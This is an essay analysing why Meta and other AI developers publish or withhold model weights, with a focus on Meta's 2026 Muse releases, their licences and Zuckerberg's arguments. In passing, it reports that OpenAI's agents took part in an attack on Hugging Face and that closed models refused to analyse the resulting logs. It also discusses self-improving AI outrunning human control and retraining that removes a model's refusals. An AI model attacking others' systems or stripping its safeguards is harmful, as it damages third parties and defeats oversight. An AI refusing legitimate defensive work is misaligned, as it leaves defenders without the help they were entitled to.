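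Zuckerberg's position differs from that of LeCun, who puts the risk of extinction at practically nothing. Zuckerberg's argument assumes that the danger is real, since harmless AI would not need checks. He still finds it surprising that AI developers talk so much about doom, and he may think the probability is low. But by August 2026, such doubts could no longer be the main basis for explaining Meta's policy by the beliefs of Zuckerberg, who makes the decisions. That explanation had to rest on his view of where a catastrophe would come from.

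The view has some merit. A laboratory that used a very capable model only internally could gain an enormous advantage before outsiders knew the model existed, and people who disagree with Zuckerberg about open weights worry about this too. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote, also relied on rivals restraining each other, but those rivals were governments, and the paper argued for keeping the most dangerous models away from everyone else. Zuckerberg extends the idea to billions of individuals.

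This would work only if those individuals' agents were reasonably independent of one another. If most of them run on three or four models, a flaw in one model is a flaw in hundreds of millions of agents. Zuckerberg partly recognises this when he says it would help if several laboratories had models with different values. The July attack on Hugging Face is an awkward precedent for his theory, though. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in, when one might have hoped from his theory that some would obstruct it.

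He also claims that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment, by which he means making an agent share its user's goals. He argues that people would not otherwise trust an agent with their private affairs. But users can judge an agent only by what they see it do in ordinary situations, and people fear that very capable systems might behave well only until the situation changes. Billions of people also use Facebook and Instagram, but that does not prove that the feeds serve their interests.

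### Where the argument has most trouble

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system does the research needed to build a better version of itself, which then does the same. Zuckerberg concedes that this could destroy the balance. He writes that a system working on its own efficiency might get "100x or more intelligence" out of the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else combined. He adds that a lab that refuses to let its AI do this will fall behind.

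Suppose one company owns 2 of the world's 100 units of computing power. If its system becomes 100 times as efficient, those 2 units do the work of 200, while the rest of the world has 98.

Zuckerberg proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to devote what they need to self-improvement to stay competitive, while people direct the "significant majority" of the total. By his own reasoning, the share of hardware that people direct is a poor measure of their control. If a company gives 10 of its 100 units to self-improvement and keeps 90 for its users, a hundredfold gain lets those 10 do the work of 1,000. Users would still direct most of the work only if the company soon applied the same improvements to their 90 units, which would then do the work of 9,000.

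The equivalent step between companies would be to publish the improved model or the method behind it. So if the aim is a balance of power, the case for open weights is strongest for the most capable models, at the time when a company would lose the most by publishing them. Zuckerberg doesn't draw that conclusion. Elsewhere in the essay he says that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", which gives a company a reason to keep its lead.

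He also writes that an AI improving itself is by definition pursuing its own goals, and that this need not be harmful as long as people hold the balance of power. He says laboratories should watch such a system and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if it misbehaves, but not what would count as misbehaviour or who would have to stop. His argument also relies on the balance of power in the one case where he has admitted it might fail.

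Giving everyone a superintelligent lawyer might leave no one with an advantage, but the same reasoning doesn't work for biological risk. If everyone had a superintelligent virologist, one person could still start an epidemic, and everyone else's virologists would have to catch up with it. Zuckerberg offers no comparable thought experiment for biology. His answer is government control of dangerous materials and faster approval of medicines. Both may be good policies, but the first is a restriction imposed by a central authority, the kind of measure he distrusts elsewhere.

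He suggests that people have rarely made harmful compounds because doing so is less profitable than cyberattacks. That may be part of the reason, but making such compounds is also difficult. A model that made it easier would weaken that protection, and low profits would not deter people whose aim is to kill.

The essay's practical recommendations closely match Meta's business, though that does not make it insincere. Zuckerberg writes that most other labs build AI for companies and governments while Meta builds it for individuals, and that the future will be better for individuals if Meta's principles lead. An analyst in Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* took the more cynical view that Zuckerberg wanted to be part of the conversation now that people like Dario Amodei write long essays about humanity's future.

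Zuckerberg called open source a positive force against centralisation, then wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He did not say which ones, or how they would compare with the models Meta sold.

Someone could also accept every premise of his essay and still publish no weights. He argues for wide access to powerful AI and describes several ways to provide it, including free apps and an auction that would keep the price of computing power low. A company that sells its strongest model to anyone who pays is not, strictly speaking, keeping it for itself. Published weights do give people more lasting access, because the company cannot withdraw them or raise the price.

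### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, training the small model partly on the large one's outputs. *Optime 30B* (arpecious, 2026), the page for a model that another developer built from Glimmer, repeats Meta's description of Glimmer as a model for autonomous agents. Constellation Research's analyst thought Glimmer more interesting than the essay, since many businesses want to run a model on their own machines to keep their data private. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets them do almost anything with it. Meta gave up little by releasing the weights, because a model with 30 billion weights can't meet the needs of a customer who requires one as strong as Muse Spark.

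Muse Spark Open, published on 15 October, is the more important release. It uses 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token. It accepts text, images, audio and video, up to a million tokens at a time.

Muse Spark Open is fast enough to use on desktop computers because only a small share of its weights is active for each token. A computer has to read those weights from memory each time, and Meta gives the memory speed of Apple's M5 Ultra chip as 1.2 terabytes a second. At one byte per weight, two computers with that chip, working in turn, could therefore produce at most about 29 tokens a second. If the model used all its weights for every token, they would produce between one and two. In July 2025 Zuckerberg had told investors that some models were too large to be practical for most people. Muse Spark Open is twice the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, but a small company can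 run it on two expensive computers.

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg gave Apple's control of the iPhone as a major reason for supporting open AI. Meta's work with Apple on this looks odd after that, but Apple doesn't decide which programs people may run on a Mac the way it largely does on the iPhone.

Meta compared the model with other open models in its own benchmark table. These are the results that Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, picked out:

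| Test | Muse Spark Open | Other open models |
|---|---|---|
| JobBench (work by AI agents) | 61.8 | Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, 31.1; Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, 27.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 76.4 | Kimi K3, 85; GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 also higher |
| MCP-Atlas (choosing and using software tools) | 89.2 | All lower, including the Chinese models |

Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 are Chinese models. MCP-Atlas tests whether a model given a task in plain language can work out which of 220 tools to use and in what order. The result matters for agents, but Meta chose the tests and ran the comparison. Lambert, who used the independent Artificial Analysis index, put Muse Spark Open above GLM 5.2, close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM 5.3 and the three-month-old Kimi K3. He estimated that the week's American releases had roughly halved the gap between the best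 American and Chinese open models.

Some observers suspected that Meta's extra safety training had damaged the model, because it scored below Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had released in September. Lambert thought it much more likely that Meta had started from version 1.2, in which case the safety training lowered the model's score on the index by only about one point. Riley also gives version 1.2 as the starting point.

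### What the Muse Model License asks for

Muse Glimmer's licence has hardly any conditions. For Muse Spark Open, Meta wrote a new licence that brings back several terms from Llama. Products built on the model must carry a label naming it, and Meta forbids its use for military purposes or in critical infrastructure. According to Riley, developers pay nothing to adapt the model or put it into their own software. Lambert says companies may also use it internally.

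The new term concerns companies that sell access to the model over the internet. Riley reports that such a company needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue has passed $20 million over 12 months. Lambert gives the figure as $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, and describes it as covering the whole business of a company that deploys the model. Nearly every serious hosting company would need Meta's agreement under the annual figure, while many start-ups would be exempt under the monthly one.

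Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users exempted the smaller firms that specialise in hosting models, so Meta could not charge the large clouds much. A limit based on revenue also applies to many of those smaller hosts.

An example shows why that matters to a company with its own paid interface. Suppose a customer sends a million tokens and gets 100,000 back. At Meta's July prices of $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, the customer pays $1.68. Suppose also that the computing costs any supplier $1, a figure invented for this example.

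If anyone could host the model freely, hosts would undercut each other until the job cost little more than $1. Meta would have to match that price or lose the customer, and either way it would lose its 68 cents of profit. If the host instead has to pay Meta 50 cents per job under an agreement, it cannot charge less than $1.50, so it can't undercut Meta by much. Meta then earns 68 cents if the customer stays and 50 cents if the customer leaves for the host. The agreement therefore reduces the sales that Meta gives up by publishing the weights (S in the first section's rule) from 68 cents on this job to 18.

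According to Riley, students, hospitals that run the model on their own computers and start-ups that build it into a product pay nothing. Few of these users would have become large customers of Meta's interface anyway, and some will write tools or find improvements that Meta can use. Lambert notes that other developers of open models are adding similar terms to share in the revenue of companies that resell access.

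The first prices fit this reading. *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists five hosts on the day after the release, all charging $1.25 and $4.25. Meta charges the same on the standard tier for Muse Spark 1.3, according to Tunguz in *the ads model reimagines ai apis*. Hosts of the same open model normally compete on price. These hosts may have copied Meta's price for the launch and could lower it later, but on that day a customer could get a newer and better model from Meta for the same price. Customers had a reason to buy Muse Spark Open from a host only if they wanted to adapt it, keep their data away from Meta or be able to change supplier.

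Lambert was pleased with the model but criticised its licence. He thought many people would ignore the licence and Meta would pursue only egregious violations. He considered a complicated licence that nobody had tested in court an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back. He also pointed out that the conditions extend to the model's outputs, which makes it unclear whether developers can safely use them to train another model.

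In October Meta attached conditions to what other people learn from Muse Spark Open, which is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's essay. In it, he defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and said the United States could not lead in open models if it restricted its own use of distillation. Meta had also reportedly used open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to help train its own.

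### Muse Wonder and the order of releases

On 12 October Meta announced Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* that Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Wonder Full scored 57.5 per cent on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, against 46.3 for Opus, although Meta cautioned in its model card that the comparison was not controlled. It scored 59 per cent on rebuilding complete programs from scratch, against 70.5 for Opus. Meta had a model close to the best that its competitors sold for the first time since Llama 3.1.

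Meta has not released the weights of its most powerful model. 第一财经's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives Wang's explanation. He said that Meta does not usually open its most powerful models, for reasons of both safety and capability, but that it considers it important to keep opening good models over time and intends to do so. "Capability" could mean that a very able model is more dangerous, or that it is worth more to Meta. The second meaning seems likelier because he named safety separately.

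Evidence supports the safety reason. Riley reports that Meta could not rule out a high level of chemical and biological risk from Wonder Full without safeguards. Those safeguards, Riley adds, include filters around the model, which anyone with the weights could leave out. But Meta had said much the same about the first Muse Spark in April, and it published a later version's weights six months afterwards. Such a finding evidently delays publication but does not rule it out.

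Both of the 2026 open releases came when Meta had something stronger that it kept closed:

| Date | Open release | Stronger closed model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full |

With Llama, Meta had published its best model. A pattern across only two releases could be coincidence, but Wang's statement describes the same practice, so it looks like policy.

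The August announcement complicates this a little. In an Instagram video that day, Zuckerberg promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's newest model, and Axios reported that the weights would follow "in coming weeks". If Meta had published them at once, it would have given away its best model. The weights took more than nine weeks to appear. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta released version 1.3 on 2 September and would not say whether it would open that one. The safety training and testing may account for the delay, and Meta may also have waited for Wonder. In either case, Zuckerberg promised the weights of his best model when he probably knew that it would not be the best for long.

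Kitson contrasts the decision on Wonder with Zuckerberg's suggestion on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta can answer that it sells access to Wonder. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to their strongest public models, so by that standard his warning applies only to the models they have not released at all.

### Commercial reasons for coming back

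Publishing an older model while selling a newer one is an ordinary business practice. The economists Shapiro and Varian call it versioning in *Information Rules*, which probably gave Spolsky his idea about complements. A seller offers a cheap or free version to people who would pay little, and makes the paid version better by enough that serious customers still buy it. Meta's licence and the timing of Muse Wonder both fit this practice.

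These terms are much harder to reconcile with the older theory that Meta publishes models to make them cheap for everyone. A company trying to drive down the price of models would want as many hosts as possible to undercut one another, and would be unlikely to charge them for permission. In 2024 Zuckerberg wanted models to be cheap because Meta did not sell them, but by October 2026 Meta was selling them.

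Meta could also expect an American open model to get more use than its scores alone would suggest. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even when the Chinese ones are released first. Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint Research told 鲍, in *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*, that most of Meta's American competitors were closed, that many developers wanted open models, and that Meta could meet the demand. Meta could do that without beating Kimi K3, as long as its model was good enough for buyers who were reluctant to rely on a Chinese one.

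On 21 October, the day of Kitson's report, TechCentral.ie also reported that some of those buyers, US federal agencies, could no longer use DeepSeek. Meta had published its model six days earlier, so this decision cannot explain the release unless Meta expected it, but it does make it more valuable to be the leading American supplier.

The benefit from outsiders' engineering is harder to judge. Meta published new software with Muse Spark Open that made individual calculations up to 3.95 times as fast, but the whole model ran only 3 per cent faster on one of AMD's chips because those calculations are a small part of the work. That is still valuable to a company that expected to spend at least $130 billion on equipment in a year. But Meta's own staff made this improvement, and they could have made it for a closed model.

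鲍 gives another commercial reason, that Zuckerberg needed to show investors the expensive new laboratory was producing something. Meta's shares had fallen by about 10 per cent that year and rose by up to 2.6 per cent on the day of the August announcement. A rise that small could have had other causes. The laboratory could also have impressed investors with a closed model, as it presumably hoped to do with Wonder.

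### China, Washington and Brussels

BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) led with Zuckerberg's call for the United States to lower barriers so that open models could compete with Chinese ones. In the essay he asks for fewer restrictions on training data, legal protection for distillation, faster construction of data centres and power plants, and no delays to releases. All of these would help Meta's closed models as much as its open ones. Publishing some weights lets Meta present these requests as a contribution to American leadership, which sounds better than asking for its own benefit when writers have sued it over pirated books.

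Wang may also believe in the national argument. In October he said that he expected open models to dominate the industry and that the centre of their development had to stay in the United States, according to Kitson. He also expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, and regarded that as a good outcome. This is surprising from a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, but it does not quite contradict the paper, which opposed publishing the most dangerous models. Chinese developers can already download better Chinese models for free, so Muse Spark Open adds little to what they have.

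European law explains the release of Muse Spark Open less well than Kitson's article suggests. The article presents the release as a way to take advantage of the EU AI Act, which spares open-source models some paperwork. But the exemption ends where a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which Constantin said in September is exactly where frontier models start. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common estimate of six operations per active weight per token, a model with 42 billion active weights reaches that after about 40 trillion tokens, which is within the range of recent large models. The exemption also requires a free licence, and Muse Spark Open's isn't one. Muse Glimmer has a better claim to the exemption because it is smaller and has an Apache licence.

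Resistance to American regulation fits the August essay better. Zuckerberg wrote it while officials were debating how much control they should have over powerful models. Instead of making laboratories wait for approval, he proposed that companies give the government engineers and early versions of a model during training, so that it could repair critical systems before the public got the finished model. He conceded that taking longer might be safer when American companies were more than a few months ahead. An open release supports his side of this debate because officials cannot recall the weights, and because more businesses will object to restrictions as more of them depend on open models.

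### How much belief can explain

If Zuckerberg's main aim were to spread power, he would most want to publish Muse Wonder. Muse Spark Open did little to change who had access to powerful AI, because anyone could already download stronger models from China. Meta claimed that the model rivalled similar products from leading Chinese developers and outperformed them in some cases, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Even if that is true, people could already download something about as good. The release did give something new to organisations that cannot or will not use Chinese models, but that benefits some customers and contributes only modestly to the balance of power between humanity and superintelligence.

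The beliefs of Meta's leaders may still have influenced the decision to publish Muse Spark Open. A purely commercial company might have published only Muse Glimmer, which cost it almost nothing, and kept the old Muse Spark as a cheaper product beside Wonder. In the rule's terms, the licence and the Chinese competition had made the costs of publishing Muse Spark Open so low that even a small B, the value Zuckerberg puts on spreading power, could tip the decision. But with costs that low, Meta might have published it even if B were zero.

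The best sign of sincerity is Zuckerberg's opposition, in the essay, to restricting access to foreign open models. He said restrictions would leave people with worse AI and concentrate power. Chinese open models are the main competition for Muse Spark Open, and they also limit what Meta can charge for its closed models. A ban would have removed the strongest free alternatives from Meta's largest market, yet he argued against it publicly, to a government that might well have listened. Meta did have something to lose from a ban, since it had used an Alibaba model in its own training, but protection from all its Chinese competitors would probably have been worth more.

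## Whether other developers' releases follow belief or business position

Meta's business and its leaders' stated views both changed between 2024 and 2026, so its history alone can't fully show which one drove its decisions about releasing weights. Other developers have different combinations of beliefs and business models. Some leaders have warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, while others think such talk does harm, and only some of their companies depend on selling access to models. We would expect weights to stay private at the companies with worried leaders if belief drives the decision, and at the companies that sell access if business does.

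### Worried leaders who published weights

Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI with several others in December 2015. Altman had written that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon. Yet both wanted OpenAI to share its work. Musk argued at the time, much as Zuckerberg did in 2026, that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate. Grave concern about AI can therefore also lead someone to favour openness.

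The founders were more cautious in private. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, emailed Musk and others that sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI. He thought it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. For now, he thought sharing was the right strategy because it helped recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI had nothing to sell then, so the exchange is better evidence of belief than most later statements.

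OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with a version of 124 million parameters and looking for misuse before each larger one. It never published GPT-3, and instead began selling access through an interface in June 2020. Between the first GPT-2 release and the sale of GPT-3, it set up a for-profit company and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI said it sold access instead of publishing because the income would pay for research, few people could run a model that large, and it could cut off people who misused it. In March 2023 Sutskever told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety for keeping GPT-4's details secret, although he expected that to change.

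OpenAI's leaders were already worried about AI when the company released GPT-2's weights, so their general concern does not explain why it withheld GPT-3's. Its new business explains the change better. But GPT-3 was also more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and a worried leader might reasonably release the smaller model and withhold the larger one.

In October 2022, Altman again considered publishing weights. He emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, before Stability AI, a start-up that published its models, did so. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit. Altman thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The first aim could reflect a safety concern, but the second is plainly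 competitive. A free weak model can ruin the market for newcomers while customers keep paying for a stronger one.

OpenAI did not publish new language model weights until August 2025. That January, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, Altman said on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". Willison quotes him adding that some colleagues disagreed and that the issue was not the company's highest priority. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave a more ordinary reason that spring, according to Willison (2025): start-ups and developers wanted models they could adapt and run on their own machines.

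OpenAI released the two models, called gpt-oss, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI tested this by training the larger model on biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" level of danger. Altman had also postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests. Concern about harm therefore affected how and when OpenAI released the models, even if it released them because of customers and competitors.

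OpenAI gave up little by publishing gpt-oss. It rated the larger model roughly equal to o4-mini, a small model it had sold since April, and launched the much stronger GPT-5 two days later. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI kept the training data and the methods behind its best models private. Meta used similar timing in October 2026 with Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder. By July 2026 OpenAI had published a few specialised safety models but no new general one, according to *Will OpenAI Release Another Open-Weight Model to Compete with Qwen and GLM?*, a summary of an online discussion.

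Musk's company, xAI, has published older models. In March 2024 Musk said there was perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance that AI would end humanity. The same month, xAI published the weights of Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters. In a statement quoted by Teslarati, xAI said this was the raw version from October 2023, before any training for conversation. Less than three weeks before the release, Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its original mission. The lawsuit gave him a reason to look more open than Altman, and that reason had little to do with either AI's dangers or sales.

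His later releases came more slowly. xAI published Grok 2's weights in August 2025, a year after launching the model, and banned people from using it to train other large models (The Decoder, *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*). Musk promised that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. He confirmed the plan in February 2026 by answering "Yes" to a question on X (TechBriefly, 2026), but users were still asking for the release in July (*Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*). Meanwhile, xAI had become SpaceXAI, part of the newly listed SpaceX (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). It released Grok 4.6 in August and kept it closed. The model scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely used index (Axios, *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026).

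A developer risks little by releasing a year-old model. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A leading company that waits much longer than four months usually publishes something people can already match for free, so it loses few sales and adds little danger. The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's October figures in *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found four to seven in tests of a model from June. A company worried about cyberattacks might therefore wait longer, but even by that standard outsiders can learn very little about Musk's beliefs from the release of Grok 2.

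### Companies that earn their money elsewhere

Google, like Meta, relies mostly on advertising, which brought in about three quarters of its parent company's revenue in 2024. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction and said that year that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Google has kept its flagship Gemini models closed, but since February 2024 it has published a separate family of smaller models, Gemma. It described the first Gemma models as products of the same research as Gemini, but the largest had only 7 billion parameters. Gemma 4 has the Apache 2.0 licence, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Google has never published a Gemini flagship, even an old one, so unlike with Grok, there is no simple delay to measure.

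Google also relies on advertising but has not released Gemini's weights, so reliance on advertising is not enough to make a company open. Unlike Meta in 2024, Google had a large cloud business through which it could sell access to its models. Hassabis's concern about catastrophic risk could also explain the policy, so Google fits both explanations.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI, publishes its Nemotron models and much of their training data, and it doesn't keep a stronger general language model to sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, including what he took to be Amodei's view that only Anthropic should build something so frightening. But Huang would have a reason to publish even if he shared those fears, because anyone who adapts or runs a free model needs chips. Axios' *Big Tech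 lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) says that for companies selling such equipment, "the more models the merrier." This is the complement argument from Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, and it fits Nvidia better than Meta because Nvidia sells the complement directly.

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer before she founded the American company Thinking Machines Lab, which published Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. The Register's *Former OpenAI CTO does what Altman won't* (2026) contrasts the two companies in its headline. Murati had said in 2023 that bad actors could misuse AI, so she was not indifferent to harm. Her company's first product was a service for fine-tuning open models, and a good free model gives customers more reason to use that service. But she may also have left OpenAI partly because she wanted to run things differently.

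### Companies that depend on selling models

Anthropic gets most of its income from access to its Claude models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts its annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of AI going "really, really badly". Anthropic has published no Claude weights, which would be expected whether releases follow belief or business position.

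Anthropic's decision to withhold the weights of its oldest models is harder to explain. It stopped offering Claude 2 in July 2025 and later promised to preserve the weights of the models it had offered publicly. Claude 2 is much weaker than models people can download for free, so publishing its weights would lose no sales and could hardly help a terrorist. Anthropic may worry about copyright claims or about setting a precedent. It may also see nothing to gain, like the leader in the first section's third example, who saw no risk and still withheld the model.

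DeepSeek also sells access to its models, but it generally publishes its best model when it goes on sale. A hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its early work, so DeepSeek needed the income less than Anthropic did. In a 2024 interview, Liang said that closed models gave only a temporary advantage and that publishing earned respect and attracted talented people. He has said almost nothing in public about catastrophic risk. A senior DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, raised a different worry from extinction in November 2025, when he warned that AI might take over most human work within 20 years.

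The start-up Moonshot has a smaller financial cushion than DeepSeek but still published Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Three days later Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion, according to Tunguz. Build Fast with AI's *OpenAI's IPO Is Coming* (2026) reported on 10 August that the weights of Qwen 3.8 were arriving. Alibaba does not always release its largest model, and it kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. When it does release a model for free, it can still earn money from people who run it on Alibaba's cloud.

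These companies go against the simple prediction that anyone who sells access will keep the weights private. Their position may make openness less costly than it looks:

- Many foreign businesses would not send their data to a Chinese company but might run its model on their own machines or an American host's.
- American export controls limit how many chips Chinese developers can buy. A company that can't serve every customer loses less when somebody else does.
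- Kimi K3 would fill about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, so most people who want it still have to pay someone to run it.

These explanations are all plausible, but they come close to finding a business reason afterwards for whatever a company does. A better test would come if DeepSeek or Moonshot overtook the American companies, because it would then have a lead to protect and more customers willing to pay a high price. If it kept publishing its best models for years after that, the commercial explanation would be hard to defend.

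### The open letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking American officials not to restrict open models prematurely. Some officials were then considering limits on Chinese open models. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 initial signatories. PPC Land reported 77, including Google and OpenAI, and by 3 August there were more than 270.

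The signatories held very different beliefs about AI. Altman and Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction, Musk's SpaceX also signed the letter, and Huang used the letter for his first post on X. They could agree partly because the letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that defenders also need strong models. Shortly before the letter, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which used open models to analyse the logs because closed ones refused, Axios reported.

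Signing required very little of a company, because nobody promised to publish anything. Google and OpenAI kept their best models closed afterwards. Signing also helped them answer David Sacks, who had accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Fortune (2026) asked whether the support was genuine. PPC Land relays an unnamed source's claim that leading laboratories or their allies had proposed a ban on open models to the administration every three to five months. The source named no laboratory, so the claim doesn't show that any signatory had lobbied for a ban.

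Business position predicts who signed less well than it predicts who releases weights. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell closed models, but Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline to sign. Amodei agreed that open weights widened access and gave customers more control. According to Anthropic, he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His beliefs are a good explanation for the refusal to sign, which brought Anthropic considerable criticism.

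But a company's signature didn't mean that its staff were unworried. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI's chief scientist signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, a few days later. It asked the government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A missing signature is also weak evidence that a company opposed the letter. Thinking Machines is not on Microsoft's list, although it had published Inkling nine days before the letter.

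### Comparing the two predictions

The table lists some companies twice because their policies changed. "High" concern means the leader has publicly described AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival, whatever he thinks the odds are.

| Developer and date | Leader's stated concern | Sells access to models | Best model's weights | Delay or substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2019 | High | No | Open | Nine months |
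| xAI, March 2024 | High | A little, through X subscriptions | Open, raw version | Five months after training |
| OpenAI, 2026 | High | Main business | Closed | gpt-oss, from August 2025 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | High | Main business | Closed | Nothing published |
| SpaceXAI, 2026 | High | Part of its business | Closed | Grok 2, a year old when published |
| Google, 2026 | High | Part of its business | Closed | Smaller Gemma models |
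| Meta, July 2024 | Low | Hardly | Open | None |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Low | Hardly | Open | None |
| Meta, October 2026 | Some | A new, small business | Closed | An older Muse Spark |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Little on record | Main business | Open | Usually none |
| Moonshot, 2026 | Little on record | Main business | Open | Usually none |
| Alibaba, 2026 | Little on record | Part of its business | Open | About three weeks for Qwen 3.8 |

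Whether a company sells access to its models correctly predicts its release decision in all nine American cases, if Meta's small new business counts as selling access, but in none of the three Chinese cases. The leader's level of concern about catastrophic risk gives a clear prediction in eight of the twelve cases, and six of those predictions are correct. The two wrong predictions are for OpenAI in 2019 and xAI in 2024, when worried leaders published their companies' best work. The prediction is unclear for Meta in October 2026 and for the three Chinese companies.

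This gives the commercial explanation a modest advantage. The two cases that leaders' concern about risk fails to predict, GPT-2 and Grok-1, involved models that were weak by later standards, so a leader who feared future systems could have thought them harmless. Without those two cases, the columns agree in every American case except Meta's change of policy. A dozen cases are too few for a firm conclusion, particularly since three of the companies appear twice.

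How far a company trails the leaders may matter as much as either column. Nvidia and the Chinese developers publish their best models while trailing the leaders, as xAI did in 2024, while in 2026 the American companies at or near the front keep theirs closed. Publishing wins a trailing company users and gives away little that its competitors want. Meta was an exception when it kept the first Muse Spark closed while still behind in coding and long tasks.

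Leaders' statements about risk can serve their businesses, so statements they made before they had money at stake are more reliable. Altman and Musk called AI a threat to humanity before they founded OpenAI, and Amodei co-wrote a paper on preventing AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Their concern was probably sincere, but we can't infer from that how much it influenced a particular release.

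Their beliefs may also have shaped their companies' businesses. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI partly over safety and wanted to study the most capable models, which are expensive to train. If someone wants to build such models but thinks publishing them could be dangerous, they have few ways to pay for them except selling access. If that is how Anthropic came to sell access, a table that attributes its closed policy to its business understates the influence of its founders' beliefs.

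This is less of a problem for Meta, which made its money from advertising long before it had a language model. Zuckerberg chose to start selling access to Meta's models in 2026, but he has never suggested that he did so out of fear of open weights.
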